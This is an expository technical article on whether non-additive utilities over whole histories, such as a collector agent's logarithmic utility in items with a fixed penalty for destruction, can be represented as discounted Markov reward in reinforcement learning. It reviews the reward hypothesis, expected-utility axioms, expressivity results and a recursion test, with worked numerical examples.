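# Representing non-additive utilities as discounted reward in reinforcement learning

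## The question and a running example

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn from the results of its actions to collect as much reward as possible. Reward is a number the agent receives after each action. In the standard theory, the agent's only goal is to maximize the expected sum of these numbers, usually with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

Some goals don't come in this form. A collector may care a great deal about the first specimen and hardly at all about the hundredth, and may regard its own destruction as a loss of the same size whenever it happens. Such a goal gives one score to a whole course of events, and that score is not obviously a sum of scores for separate moments. Can we rewrite such a goal as rewards without changing what the agent ought to do, and if so, what are the drawbacks?

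### Rewards and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook treats this as a requirement on the state rather than on the problem, meaning that the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. If a state leaves out some of this information, the modeller can add it.

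The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, which is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the charge is low) go back and recharge. Searching sometimes reduces a high charge to low, and it sometimes drains a low charge completely, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it.

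A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. "Search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy in which every probability is 0 or 1.

A Markov reward r(s, a, s′) is a number that depends only on the current transition. The robot gets +1 for each can and −3 for each rescue. A rule that gave +1 for the first can and +0.5 for every later one would not be a Markov reward on these states, because the battery level does not record earlier cans.

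The discounted return adds the rewards up:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, the rewards −1, 2, 6, 3, 2 give −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2. An agent with γ near 0 considers little beyond the next reward, and it gives later rewards more weight as γ approaches 1. Discounting also keeps the return finite in a process that never ends, where a plain sum of rewards can be infinite, as long as γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. If the process is sure to end, one can set γ = 1, which removes the discounting.

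The value function gives the expected return from each state under a policy:

V(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

The return is the first reward plus γ times the return from the next step onward, so the value of a state is the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For the robot, this gives two linear equations in two unknowns. Suppose the robot collects two cans on average when it searches and one when it waits. Suppose also that a search on a high charge leaves it high 80% of the time, that a search on a low charge ends in a rescue half the time, and that γ = 0.9. The value of starting with a high charge is then 10 if the robot always waits, 13.8 if it always searches, and 16.9 if it searches when the charge is high and recharges when it is low. The agent's problem is to find the policy with the highest value.

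### Utilities over whole histories

Decision theory starts from the other end. Its raw material here is the history, the full sequence of observations (or states) and actions from the start. A history utility U(h) gives each complete history h a single number, and the agent maximises the expectation of that number:

EU(π) = Σ P(h | π) · U(h), summed over all histories h

The running example is a robot whose utility is 1 if it has visited every room in the building by evening and 0 otherwise. A visit to the kitchen contributes to this utility only if the robot also visits every other room by evening.

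Every discounted return is a history utility, since one can compute it from the history. The open question is whether every history utility can be written as a discounted return. A history utility is additive if it equals a sum of Markov rewards, discounted or not, on the original states. The robot that must visit every room shows why one might doubt that all utilities are additive.

Why should an agent have a utility whose expectation it maximises in the first place? The usual answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and an agent's preferences between them. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, apply it to lotteries over histories. The theorem puts four conditions on the preferences:

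- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change their order. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
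- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks A at least as high as B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B. The function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, so the only other functions that represent the same preferences are those obtained by multiplying u by a positive constant and adding any constant.

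Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a utility of, say, 4.3 means nothing by itself, and that utilities get their meaning from the preferences they represent. They extend the point to rewards. A utility function that ranks certain outcomes correctly may still misrepresent preferences between gambles. Suppose one agent has utility N and another has utility ln(1+N), where N is the number of items. Both prefer more items to fewer. Given a choice between three items for certain and a fair coin flip between none and eight, the first agent takes the flip, which yields four items on average. The second takes the three items, because their utility is ln 4 = 1.386, while the flip's expected utility is half of ln 9, or 1.099.

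*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states the theorem for lotteries over a general set of outcomes, with no mention of time, states or steps. Applied to histories, the theorem gives one number for each history but doesn't specify how to split that number among the moments in the history.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the textbook, proposed in 2004 that the splitting is always possible, or at least that nothing important is lost by assuming so. His claim, known as the reward hypothesis, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...", namely reward. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, credit the hypothesis to Sutton and Michael Littman together.

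If the hypothesis holds, anything proved about reward maximisers is true of all goal-directed agents. Bowling and colleagues combine it with John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and draw the stronger conclusion that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence. If the hypothesis fails, there are agents with coherent goals to which the theorems about reward maximisers do not apply, at least not without further argument.

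Researchers disagree about whether the reward hypothesis holds. Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, argue that no scalar Markov reward can express certain multi-objective, risk-averse and modal tasks (modal tasks concern what the agent could do, as well as what it does). Bowling and colleagues identify the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds, rather than calling it true or false. These conditions are the four above and a fifth about how preferences carry over from one time to another.

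The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Bowling and colleagues also accept that some risk-sensitive goals have no Markov reward on the original states, and they add that a richer state can fix this. They also note that if the reward may depend on the entire history, the hypothesis is trivially true for any agent that meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The hypothesis has real content when the reward must be Markov, and whether it holds then depends heavily on the choice of state.

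Work on universal agents has long considered utilities other than reward sums. The usual model is AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an earlier proposal to replace the reward sum with a single utility for the whole sequence of actions and observations. It then proposes a utility over the agent's actions and the program that runs the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, have since treated a general class of such utilities rigorously.

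### The collector

One small agent is enough to raise the main problems. Each round, the collector either gathers or stops. Gathering yields one item for certain, and then destroys the collector with probability p = 0.01. Stopping ends the episode safely. Items still count after destruction, including the item from the fatal round; one can picture a probe that sends each find home before it meets the next hazard. Write N for the number of items, and let D be 1 if the collector ends up destroyed and 0 if it does not. Its utility is

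U = ln(1 + N) − 5D

where ln is the natural logarithm. The 1 inside the logarithm makes the utility zero for a collector that stops at once with nothing. The 5 is the terminal penalty P, a fixed loss that does not depend on when destruction comes.

The logarithm gives diminishing returns. The first item adds ln 2 − ln 1 = 0.693 to the utility, the second adds 0.405, and the twentieth adds ln 21 − ln 20 = 0.049, about a fourteenth as much as the first. The penalty for destruction is large compared with these gains. A collector that is destroyed needs at least 148 items to end with more utility than one that gathers nothing and survives.

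Consider the plan "gather twice, then stop". It can lead to three histories.

| What happens | Probability | N | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction in the first round | 0.01 | 1 | 0.693 − 5 = −4.307 |
| Destruction in the second round | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 | 2 | 1.099 − 5 = −3.901 |
| Survival of both rounds, then a safe stop | 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 | 2 | 1.099 |

Weighting each utility by its probability gives an expected utility of 0.995. Gathering once and then stopping gives 0.693 − 0.05 = 0.643, and stopping immediately gives 0. The collector prefers the first of these three plans.

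An MDP of the collector needs only three states: active, stopped and destroyed. The hazard is one in a hundred in every round, so predicting the next state does not require the number of items. The three states therefore satisfy the Markov property, but they omit the number of items, which the utility depends on.

The logarithm is hard to represent with a Markov reward. Each time the collector gathers and survives, the transition is the same, from active to active, so the reward is the same too. But the utility rises by 0.693, then by 0.405, then by less again. Discounting also shrinks later rewards, so this mismatch alone doesn't rule out a discounted sum. We still need to test whether any choice of γ shrinks them in the right way.

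The penalty causes a different problem. The transition from active to destroyed is visible in the three states, so giving it a reward of −5 requires no memory of the past. But discounting shrinks that reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward of −5 in the twentieth round is worth only −0.68 when discounted to the start, while the utility subtracts the full 5 in any round.

We start with the logarithm. We state exactly what a reward has to reproduce, then test whether a discounted sum can reproduce it and, if it can't, add a count of the items to the state. We set the penalty for destruction after choosing the discount factor γ, because the right penalty depends on γ. Once the logarithm and the penalty are both represented, we can work out how the collector should behave and compute its policy.

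## Stating the utility and what a reward must reproduce

Whether a reward can represent the collector's utility depends on what counts as representing it. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. They also prove that Markov rewards can express almost none of the tasks in three broad classes. The two results are compatible because they use different standards of success. So before we look for a reward, we have to decide how closely it must match the utility and whether the logarithm applies to each history or to an average over histories.

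### Three standards of match

The weakest standard requires only that the reward and the utility have the same optimal policy. If that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, it is easy to construct such a reward. The agent receives 1 whenever it takes the action the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy then yields 1 at every step, and no other behaviour can yield more.

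This reward is nearly useless because someone must already know the optimal policy to write it down, which leaves the agent nothing to work out. It also ranks the other policies badly. For example, a robot that wastes a second loses as much reward as one that scratches a customer's car, provided both then return to the prescribed actions. Skalse and Abate reject the standard for this second reason. In a hard problem such as robotics, training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies it does find.

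The trick also has limits. Skalse and Abate show that a set of policies is exactly the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if it consists of all policies that choose from a list of permitted actions in each state. So no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, since if all three actions are permitted, playing rock every time is also optimal. The collector's problem is simpler, because its three states allow only two deterministic policies, stopping at once and gathering until destroyed, and neither is "gather ten times, then stop".

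A stronger standard asks for the same ordering of all policies: one policy must have a higher expected return than another exactly when it has a higher expected utility. The strongest asks for the same value for every history, apart from the choice of scale and zero point that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves open:

G(h) = a + b · U(h), with b > 0 and the same a and b for every history h

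It is easy to make a differ between histories by accident. Suppose γ = 1 and a programmer adds 0.1 to every reward to make the numbers positive. A twenty-step history then gains 2 while a one-step history gains 0.1, which gives the agent a reason to prolong the episode.

### One environment or all of them

Each standard can apply to one known environment or to many. Suppose the collector must either stop at once or gather once and then stop. With a 1% hazard, gathering has the higher expected utility, 0.643 against 0 for stopping. A reward of 1 per item with no penalty for destruction ranks the two plans correctly. But it gives the same return whether the collector survives or is destroyed, although the utilities are 0.693 and −4.307. This error changes the decision if the hazard rises to 20%. The expected utility of gathering then falls to 0.693 − 1 = −0.307, so the collector should stop,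 but gathering still has the higher return.

A reward whose return matches the utility on every history can't fail in this way. Expected return is the sum of P(h | π) · G(h) over all histories. If G(h) = a + b · U(h) with b > 0, that sum equals a + b · EU(π) whatever the probabilities are, so the reward orders policies correctly under any hazard.

For some tasks, no reward meets even the ordering standard across environments. One of Skalse and Abate's examples is the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to where it started. In any single environment, a designer can work out which states have no way back and penalise the agent for entering them. Those states differ between environments, so no single reward expresses the instruction everywhere. Skalse and Abate conclude that a reward tailored to one known environment misses the purpose of reinforcement learning, which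 is to pursue a task in an environment the agent doesn't yet know. That objection is strong for a robot entering an unfamiliar building, but weaker when the designer has a complete model, as we do for the collector.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues studied the case of one known environment. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and an agent, Bob, who maximises reward. Alice must first decide what the task is and then find a reward that conveys it. The paper considers three things that a task might be:

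- A set of acceptable policies. Every acceptable policy must have a higher expected return from the start than every other policy. In the strict version, the acceptable policies must also tie with one another.
- A partial ordering of policies. Alice can call some policies great, some good and some bad, and leave other pairs unranked.
- A partial ordering of histories of a fixed length. This allows tasks such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that a halfway point within twenty".

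For each kind of task, they found an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses. Their main example has two states and two actions, and the task is to use a different action in each state. To see why it fails, suppose the agent alternates between the states whatever it does. Write V₁₂ for the value of taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and so on. Each value is a contribution from the first state plus a contribution from the second, so

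V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂

The task needs both V₁₂ and V₂₁ to be higher than both V₁₁ and V₂₂, which would make the left side larger than the right. In the strict version, where the two acceptable policies must both be optimal, changing the transition probabilities or γ doesn't help either, because both actions would then be optimal in each state, making all four policies optimal.

"Always move in the same direction" on a grid is a more natural example. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. A Markov reward that makes all four optimal also makes it optimal to go left in one square and up in the next. If the state also records the direction of the first move, a Markov reward can express the task by rewarding the agent for repeating that direction.

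Reproducing a partial ordering of histories is a weaker requirement than reproducing choices between gambles. With γ = 1, a reward of 1 per item ranks all the histories in which the collector survives in the same order as ln(1+N), but it gets the collector's choices between gambles wrong.

Abel and Ho now describe this line of research in terms borrowed from linguistics, with rewards as the syntax of a goal and preferences over policies as its meaning. A language of goals may then be unable to express some meanings. They also compare these languages by ease of computation. Markov rewards express less than several alternatives, but they work with dynamic programming, the standard method of computing the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. The original 2021 theorem says only that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward expresses. Abel and Ho restate it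 too strongly, writing that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. In an environment with one state and two actions, Alice can accept the first action, the second or both, and a Markov reward expresses each of these choices.

### Finding a reward or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm for each kind of task that finds a suitable reward if there is one and otherwise reports that there is none. It works because expected return is linear in the rewards. For each policy, let ρ(s, a) be the discounted number of times that the agent can expect to take action a in state s:

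ρ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t), summed over all steps t

The value of the policy is then the sum of ρ(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions. If we treat the rewards as unknowns, "this policy is better than that one" becomes a linear inequality. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Find the neighbours of the acceptable policies, meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
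2. Compute ρ for every acceptable policy and every neighbour.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value, and every neighbour to have a value lower by at least ε.
4. Use linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints, to find the rewards with the largest ε. If this ε is above 0, the rewards express the task. If not, no Markov reward does.

Checking the neighbours is enough. A series of improvements, each changing the action in one state, leads from any unacceptable policy to an optimal one. The optimal policy is acceptable, so the series must pass through a neighbour. Every acceptable policy is better than that neighbour, which is at least as good as the starting policy.

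The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided the rewards can take any numerical value. If Alice may use only a fixed finite set of values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means no efficient method for it is known. The algorithm extends to several environments if one pools their inequalities, but a task that has a reward in each environment separately may have no single reward that works in all of them. The paper proves this with two environments in which the two actions have opposite effects, and it considers only rewards that depend on the state. In that example, a reward for the prescribed actions themselves would work in both environments.

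To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated small random environments, by default with four states, three actions and γ = 0.95, which gives 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, normally with two policies in each, and ran the algorithm on them. They varied the number of states, the number of actions, γ, the size of the set, the randomness of the transitions and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the tasks. The share of expressible tasks fell as the sets grew larger and as the acceptable policies became less alike, and it was higher when the acceptable policies didn't have to tie. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not rare among random sets of policies, but the experiment doesn't show how often a reward can't express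 a goal that a person actually has.

A second experiment tested whether an agent can learn from a reward that the algorithm designed. The environment was a four-by-three grid with a goal square and a fire square, and each move slipped sideways with probability 0.35. Alice accepted two very cautious policies, which near the fire aim at right angles to the intended direction and rely on slipping to make progress. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes, Q-learning (a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action from experience) quickly found an acceptable policy with the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned more slowly and settled on policies that didn't quite match the accepted ones. The faster learning is unsurprising because the designed reward already contained a great deal of information about the accepted policies.

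For the collector, we require the discounted reward to match the utility for every history. We have the utility as a formula, so we don't need a weaker requirement. The resulting reward will also stay correct if the hazard changes.

### Where the logarithm sits

"The agent has logarithmic utility in items" can mean two things. The collector maximises E[ln(1+N)], the average over histories of the logarithm of one plus the item count. An agent could instead maximise ln(1 + E[N]), which averages the count before taking the logarithm. The two are equal when N is certain. Otherwise ln(1 + E[N]) is higher, because the logarithm is concave.

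With a single count, ln(1 + E[N]) ranks policies exactly as E[N] does, because the logarithm is increasing. A reward of 1 per item would therefore give the same ranking. This ranking places a coin flip between no items and eight above three items for certain, because ln 5 is more than ln 4, whereas the collector prefers the three items. A modeller who wanted diminishing returns but put the logarithm outside the average would get a risk-neutral agent.

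A function of two or more averages is a different matter. Suppose an agent picks apples and pears and wants plenty of both. One might write its goal as ln E[apples] + ln E[pears], or, to avoid the logarithm of zero, as

F = ln(1 + E[apples]) + ln(1 + E[pears])

The corresponding history utility is U = ln(1 + apples) + ln(1 + pears), and the agent averages it over histories. Suppose the agent can fill its basket with eight apples, fill it with eight pears, toss a coin to choose between these two, or take the time to pick three of each.

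| Plan | Average apples and pears | F | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight apples | 8 and 0 | 2.197 | 2.197 |
| Eight pears | 0 and 8 | 2.197 | 2.197 |
| Coin flip between the two | 4 and 4 | 3.219 | 2.197 |
| Three of each | 3 and 3 | 2.773 | 2.773 |

F ranks the coin flip first, even though the flip never produces a basket with both kinds of fruit. Expected U ranks it level with the one-fruit baskets because it always produces one of them. Without the 1 inside the logarithms, the coin flip would score 2.773 under F and minus infinity under expected U.

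Which of the two is right depends on what the agent's owner wants. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the choice for multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives several rewards at once. If R is the list of discounted returns, one for each reward, and u is the user's utility function, the agent can maximise either

- u(E[R]), the utility of the expected return, or
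- E[u(R)], the expected utility of the return.

They recommend the utility of the expected return, F, when the user cares about the average over many episodes, and the expected utility, U, when the user cares about how each episode turns out. An orchard that pools the fruit from a thousand trips can use F, because the coin flips will yield about as many apples as pears, but someone who eats from one basket needs U.

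One of their examples is a mining company that pays a penalty if it delivers less than its contracts require. Suppose the contracts require 100 tonnes a year, and a risky plan yields either 60 or 160 tonnes each year with equal probability. The average is 110 tonnes, so a utility applied to the average includes no penalty, even though the company pays one in about half of all years.

The collector runs once and may not survive, so expected utility is the natural choice for it. Applying the logarithm before or after averaging makes no difference to the penalty term, since the average of 5D is 5 times the probability of destruction. Vamplew and colleagues apply u to discounted returns, whereas the collector's N is an undiscounted count, so the fortieth item is worth as much as it would have been in the first round, given the same number of other items.

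### Why no reward reproduces F

The history utility U may have no Markov reward on the original states, but adding counts to the state may make one possible. This cannot work for F, because F violates the independence condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

F assigns the same value to eight apples and eight pears. If each is mixed with eight apples at equal odds, the first mixture is still eight apples and the second is the coin flip. Independence requires the two mixtures to have equal value, but F assigns 2.197 to the apples and 3.219 to the coin flip.

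Any reward, even one that depends on the entire history, gives some return to the history with eight apples and some return to the history with eight pears. The expected return of the coin flip is halfway between them, so it can't be higher than both. F ranks the coin flip above both, so no reward orders these three plans as F does. Even the weakest standard can't be met, because if these three are the only plans, the coin flip is F's single best policy, and no reward makes it the single best. This holds whether the agent or the environment tosses the coin.

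Some functions of averages avoid this problem. A weighted sum such as 2·E[apples] + E[pears] is the expected return when the reward is 2 per apple and 1 per pear. An increasing function of a weighted sum ranks policies the same way the sum does, which is why ln(1 + E[N]) did not have the problem.

Skalse and Abate prove in Theorem 1 that these are the only exceptions for Markov rewards. Suppose an agent has k rewards R₁, …, R_k with expected returns J₁, …, J_k, and a rule ranks policies using only these returns. If a single Markov reward produces the same ranking, so does some weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + w_kR_k. The weights may be negative or zero, and the states, transitions and discount factor stay the same.

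The proof uses the expected discounted visits ρ from the algorithm above. Each J is linear in ρ. Because the rule uses only J₁ to J_k, two policies that agree on all k must tie, and the single reward must give them equal expected returns. Policies can produce enough different values of ρ to extend this result to the whole linear space around those values. The single reward's expected return must therefore be a weighted sum of J₁ to J_k, because any linear function that can't change while k other linear functions stay fixed is a weighted sum of them.

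The theorem rules out several rules that people might well want:

- Maximise the worst of the k expected returns.
- Maximise the first, and use the second only to break ties.
- Count how many of the k reach a target.
- Maximise one subject to a minimum on another, as when an agent must keep its probability of survival above some level.

Each has degenerate exceptions, for example when one of the returns is always the lowest. The rule that uses the second return only to break ties fails for a different reason than F does. It respects independence but violates continuity, because no increase in the second return can make up for even the smallest loss in the first. Skalse and Abate's Theorem 2, on non-linear transformations of each history's return, is directly relevant to the collector and is discussed with the tests in the next section.

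### The likeness to Harsanyi's theorem

Theorem 1 closely resembles a result about combining several people's preferences that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that the group as a whole does too. He also assumed that if two lotteries have the same expected utility for every person, they have the same expected utility for the group. It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. In Theorem 1, the k rewards take the place of the people, histories take the place of outcomes, and the return from the single reward takes the place of the group's utility.

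Harsanyi's theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and covers every lottery over them. But an agent may face infinitely many histories, and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over those histories. Skalse and Abate point out that Harsanyi's theorem can fail under these looser conditions, so Theorem 1 needed its own proof.

The comparison also shows what a defender of F has to argue. When two people have equal claims to one indivisible prize, many would think it better to toss a coin than to simply give the prize to either person. Harsanyi's conditions forbid that preference, since under them the coin toss can't be better than both of its possible outcomes. A defender of the coin toss can answer that the fairness of the procedure matters in itself. If so, the history should record how the agent chose, and the utility can then reward fair procedures without violating independence.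 This reply doesn't work for the agent that wants both kinds of fruit, because a basket of only apples lacks pears however fairly it was chosen.

### How to optimise a function of averages

An agent can still optimise F without a reward. Convex reinforcement learning handles objectives that can be nonlinear functions of how often a policy visits each state or takes each action there. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the linear case. Other cases include exploring all states as evenly as possible and imitating an expert by matching how often the expert visits each state.

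*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) first shows that, for some of these objectives, no fixed Markov reward has the same optimal policies. An objective such as even exploration may require the agent to randomise, but every fixed Markov reward has a deterministic optimal policy.

They get round this by changing the reward from round to round. A convex function is the upper envelope of its tangents, and each tangent is linear, so optimising along one tangent is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The task becomes a game in which one player picks a tangent, which amounts to setting a reward, and the other finds a good policy for that reward. With suitable algorithms for both players, the average of the policies approaches the optimum, and its error after K rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

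In the simplest version of the method, the reward for an apple is the slope of F with respect to apples, evaluated at the average of the baskets so far. This slope is 1/(1 + average apples), and the reward for a pear is likewise 1/(1 + average pears).

1. Begin with the policy that picks eight apples. The averages are 8 and 0, so an apple now earns 1/9 and a pear earns 1.
2. The best reply is to pick eight pears. The averages become 4 and 4, and each fruit earns 1/5.
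3. Apples and pears now tie. If the agent picks apples, the averages become 5.33 and 2.67, pears earn more, and the next round restores the balance.

The average settles at half apples and half pears. To use the result, the agent picks one of the stored policies at random and runs it, which is the coin flip that F ranks first. No single reward ever favoured the coin flip. Even at the optimum, where both fruits earn 1/5, a basket of apples is as good as the flip. The paper's title is therefore true in the limited sense that an algorithm for ordinary rewards is enough if one runs it repeatedly with different rewards.

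*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) objects that this often solves the wrong problem. The usual objective applies the function to visit frequencies averaged over infinitely many episodes, but a trading strategy or a self-driving car runs in the world a limited number of times, perhaps once. The relevant quantity is then the average of the function over actual runs. This is the same as the distinction between F and expected U.

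They bound the cost of confusing the two. Take a policy that is optimal for infinitely many episodes and use it for n episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, it falls short of the best policy for n episodes by no more than

4LT · √(2S · log(4T/δ) / n)

where S is the number of states, T is the length of an episode, and L measures how steeply the function can change. The bound halves when n quadruples, so the mistake matters less as episodes accumulate. But the bound is loose. The loss can never exceed 2L, because visit frequencies can differ by at most 2 in total. With three states, five steps and δ = 0.1, the formula drops below 2L only after about 3,200 episodes. For a single run, it tells us nothing about how large the loss really is.

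The evidence for single runs comes from three small examples that Mutti and colleagues built for the purpose, with episodes of five to twelve steps and 1,000 runs of each policy. In the exploration example, the policy that was optimal for a single run used its memory of where it had been to visit the states evenly every time. The policy that was optimal for infinitely many episodes chose at random, and some of its runs were uneven. The same happened when the task was to match an expert's visits, and the policy with memory also did clearly better in an investment problem. These examples show that the gap can exist, but not how large it is in realistic problems.

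Unlike F, the single-run objective is a history utility, and Mutti and colleagues show how to turn it into an ordinary reward. The state becomes the whole history so far, and the reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the objective's value for that history. This always works when episodes have a fixed length, but the number of states grows exponentially with that length. With ten original states and twenty steps, there are more than 10²⁰ histories. The collector should need far less memory, since its utility depends on the history only through N and D.

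### A checklist

Before looking for a reward, it helps to answer these questions in writing.

1. Can you compute the utility of one finished history from what happened in it? If the formula needs an average over histories and isn't an increasing function of a weighted sum of averages, no reward will reproduce it. The collector's formula needs only N and D.
2. Does each run count separately, or do the results of many runs go into a common pool? The collector has one run.
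3. Is the quantity inside the formula a plain total or a discounted one? N is a plain total.
4. Must the reward match the best policy, the order of all policies or the value of every history? We require every history, up to one scale and one constant.
5. In which environments must the match hold? For the collector, it must hold at any level of hazard.
6. Does the state record everything that the formula uses? The collector's three states record D but not N.

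## Testing whether the utility is already a discounted sum

Some utilities are discounted sums even though they don't look like it. For example, the logarithm of a quantity can be a discounted sum if the quantity grows by multiplication. So before adding anything to the state, we should check whether rewards on the original states already reproduce the utility.

### The recursion test

Take a history h and put one extra transition t in front of it. Write t·h for the longer history and u for the utility, with the zero point chosen so that the empty history has u = 0. The utility is a discounted sum of Markov rewards only if each transition has two numbers, r(t) and γ(t), such that for every h

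u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the transition, and γ(t) is the discount on everything after it. In a standard MDP, γ(t) is the same for all transitions. The test also allows a transition-dependent discount, which may differ from one transition to another. For a history of three transitions, applying the formula repeatedly gives

u = r(t₁) + γ(t₁) · r(t₂) + γ(t₁) · γ(t₂) · r(t₃)

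This is the ordinary discounted return if all the discounts are equal.

In the formula, u(h) is the utility h would have as a complete history. For example, a history in which the collector gathers three items and survives has utility ln 4, even if we are about to add a fourth item to the start of it.

To run the test, first let h be empty, which shows that r(t) must equal u(t), the utility of the transition alone. One longer history then determines γ(t), and every other history is a check on it. We can also compare any two histories A and B that have different utilities:

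γ(t) = [u(t·A) − u(t·B)] / [u(A) − u(B)]

An earlier transition may therefore shrink the differences between possible futures, but it must shrink all of them in the same proportion.

### The axiom behind the test

The test comes from Theorem 4.1 of Bowling and colleagues. Preferences over lotteries of finite histories have this form, with every γ(t) between 0 and 1, if and only if they meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth called temporal γ-indifference.

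The fifth axiom compares sizes of preference without using utility numbers. Suppose an agent prefers A to B by exactly as much as it prefers C to D. Then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so the agent is indifferent between a fair coin flip over A and D and a fair coin flip over B and C. Uneven odds can express other proportions in the same way. The axiom requires that, for every transition t and all A and B, the agent is indifferent between these two lotteries:

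- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with γ(t) = 1, which makes the odds even. Two histories are equally likely, and t comes before one of them. The agent must not care which history t delays, even if it much prefers one of them. For example, t might be a day's wait at an airport, with a coin flip deciding between a good holiday and a dull one. An agent with γ(t) = 1 is equally willing to wait before either holiday. An agent with γ(t) = 0.9 would rather wait before the dull one, because the wait reduces the value of whatever follows by a tenth.

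The proof is short. The first four conditions provide a utility u, and we can set it to zero for the empty history. Now let B be the empty history in the axiom. The two lotteries must have equal expected utility, and multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t) · u(A)

This is the recursion test with r(t) = u(t). Reversing the algebra shows that any utility that passes the test satisfies the axiom. The rewards are unique up to a positive scale factor. The preferences also determine the discount γ, except after transitions that can't be followed by anything of value, so a modeller who keeps the original states can't choose γ for convenience.

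Bowling and colleagues use the axiom to explain one of the inexpressible tasks that Abel and colleagues found. In this task, the agent must take a different action in each of two states. The designer therefore prefers action 2 in the second state if the agent took action 1 in the first, and action 1 if it took action 2. A discount of zero or more can't reverse the order of two futures, so no choice of rewards and discounts fits both preferences.

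### The logarithm of a count fails

Let t be a round in which the collector gathers one item and survives. Its reward must be u(t) = ln 2 = 0.693. We put t in front of histories in which the collector gathers one, two or three items and survives.

| Items in h | u(h) | u(t·h) | u(t·h) − 0.693 | Discount needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 1.099 | 0.405 | 0.585 |
| 2 | 1.099 | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.631 |
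| 3 | 1.386 | 1.609 | 0.916 | 0.661 |

The rows differ only in what comes after t, but they need three different discounts for the same transition. A constant γ and a transition-dependent discount both fail, because each gives that transition only one discount. The discount needed is 0.852 when h contains 100 items, and it keeps rising toward 1 as the number of items grows.

Histories that end in destruction require yet another discount. If h is a single fatal round that yields one item, then u(h) = −4.307 and u(t·h) = −3.901, so the discount would have to be 1.067.

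The axiom with γ(t) = 1 fails in a simple example. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the collector gets eight items or none, and the collector can add one extra item to either outcome. Adding it to the eight gives an expected utility of half of ln 10, or 1.151. Adding it to the empty outcome gives half of (ln 9 + ln 2), or 1.445, so the collector prefers to add it there.

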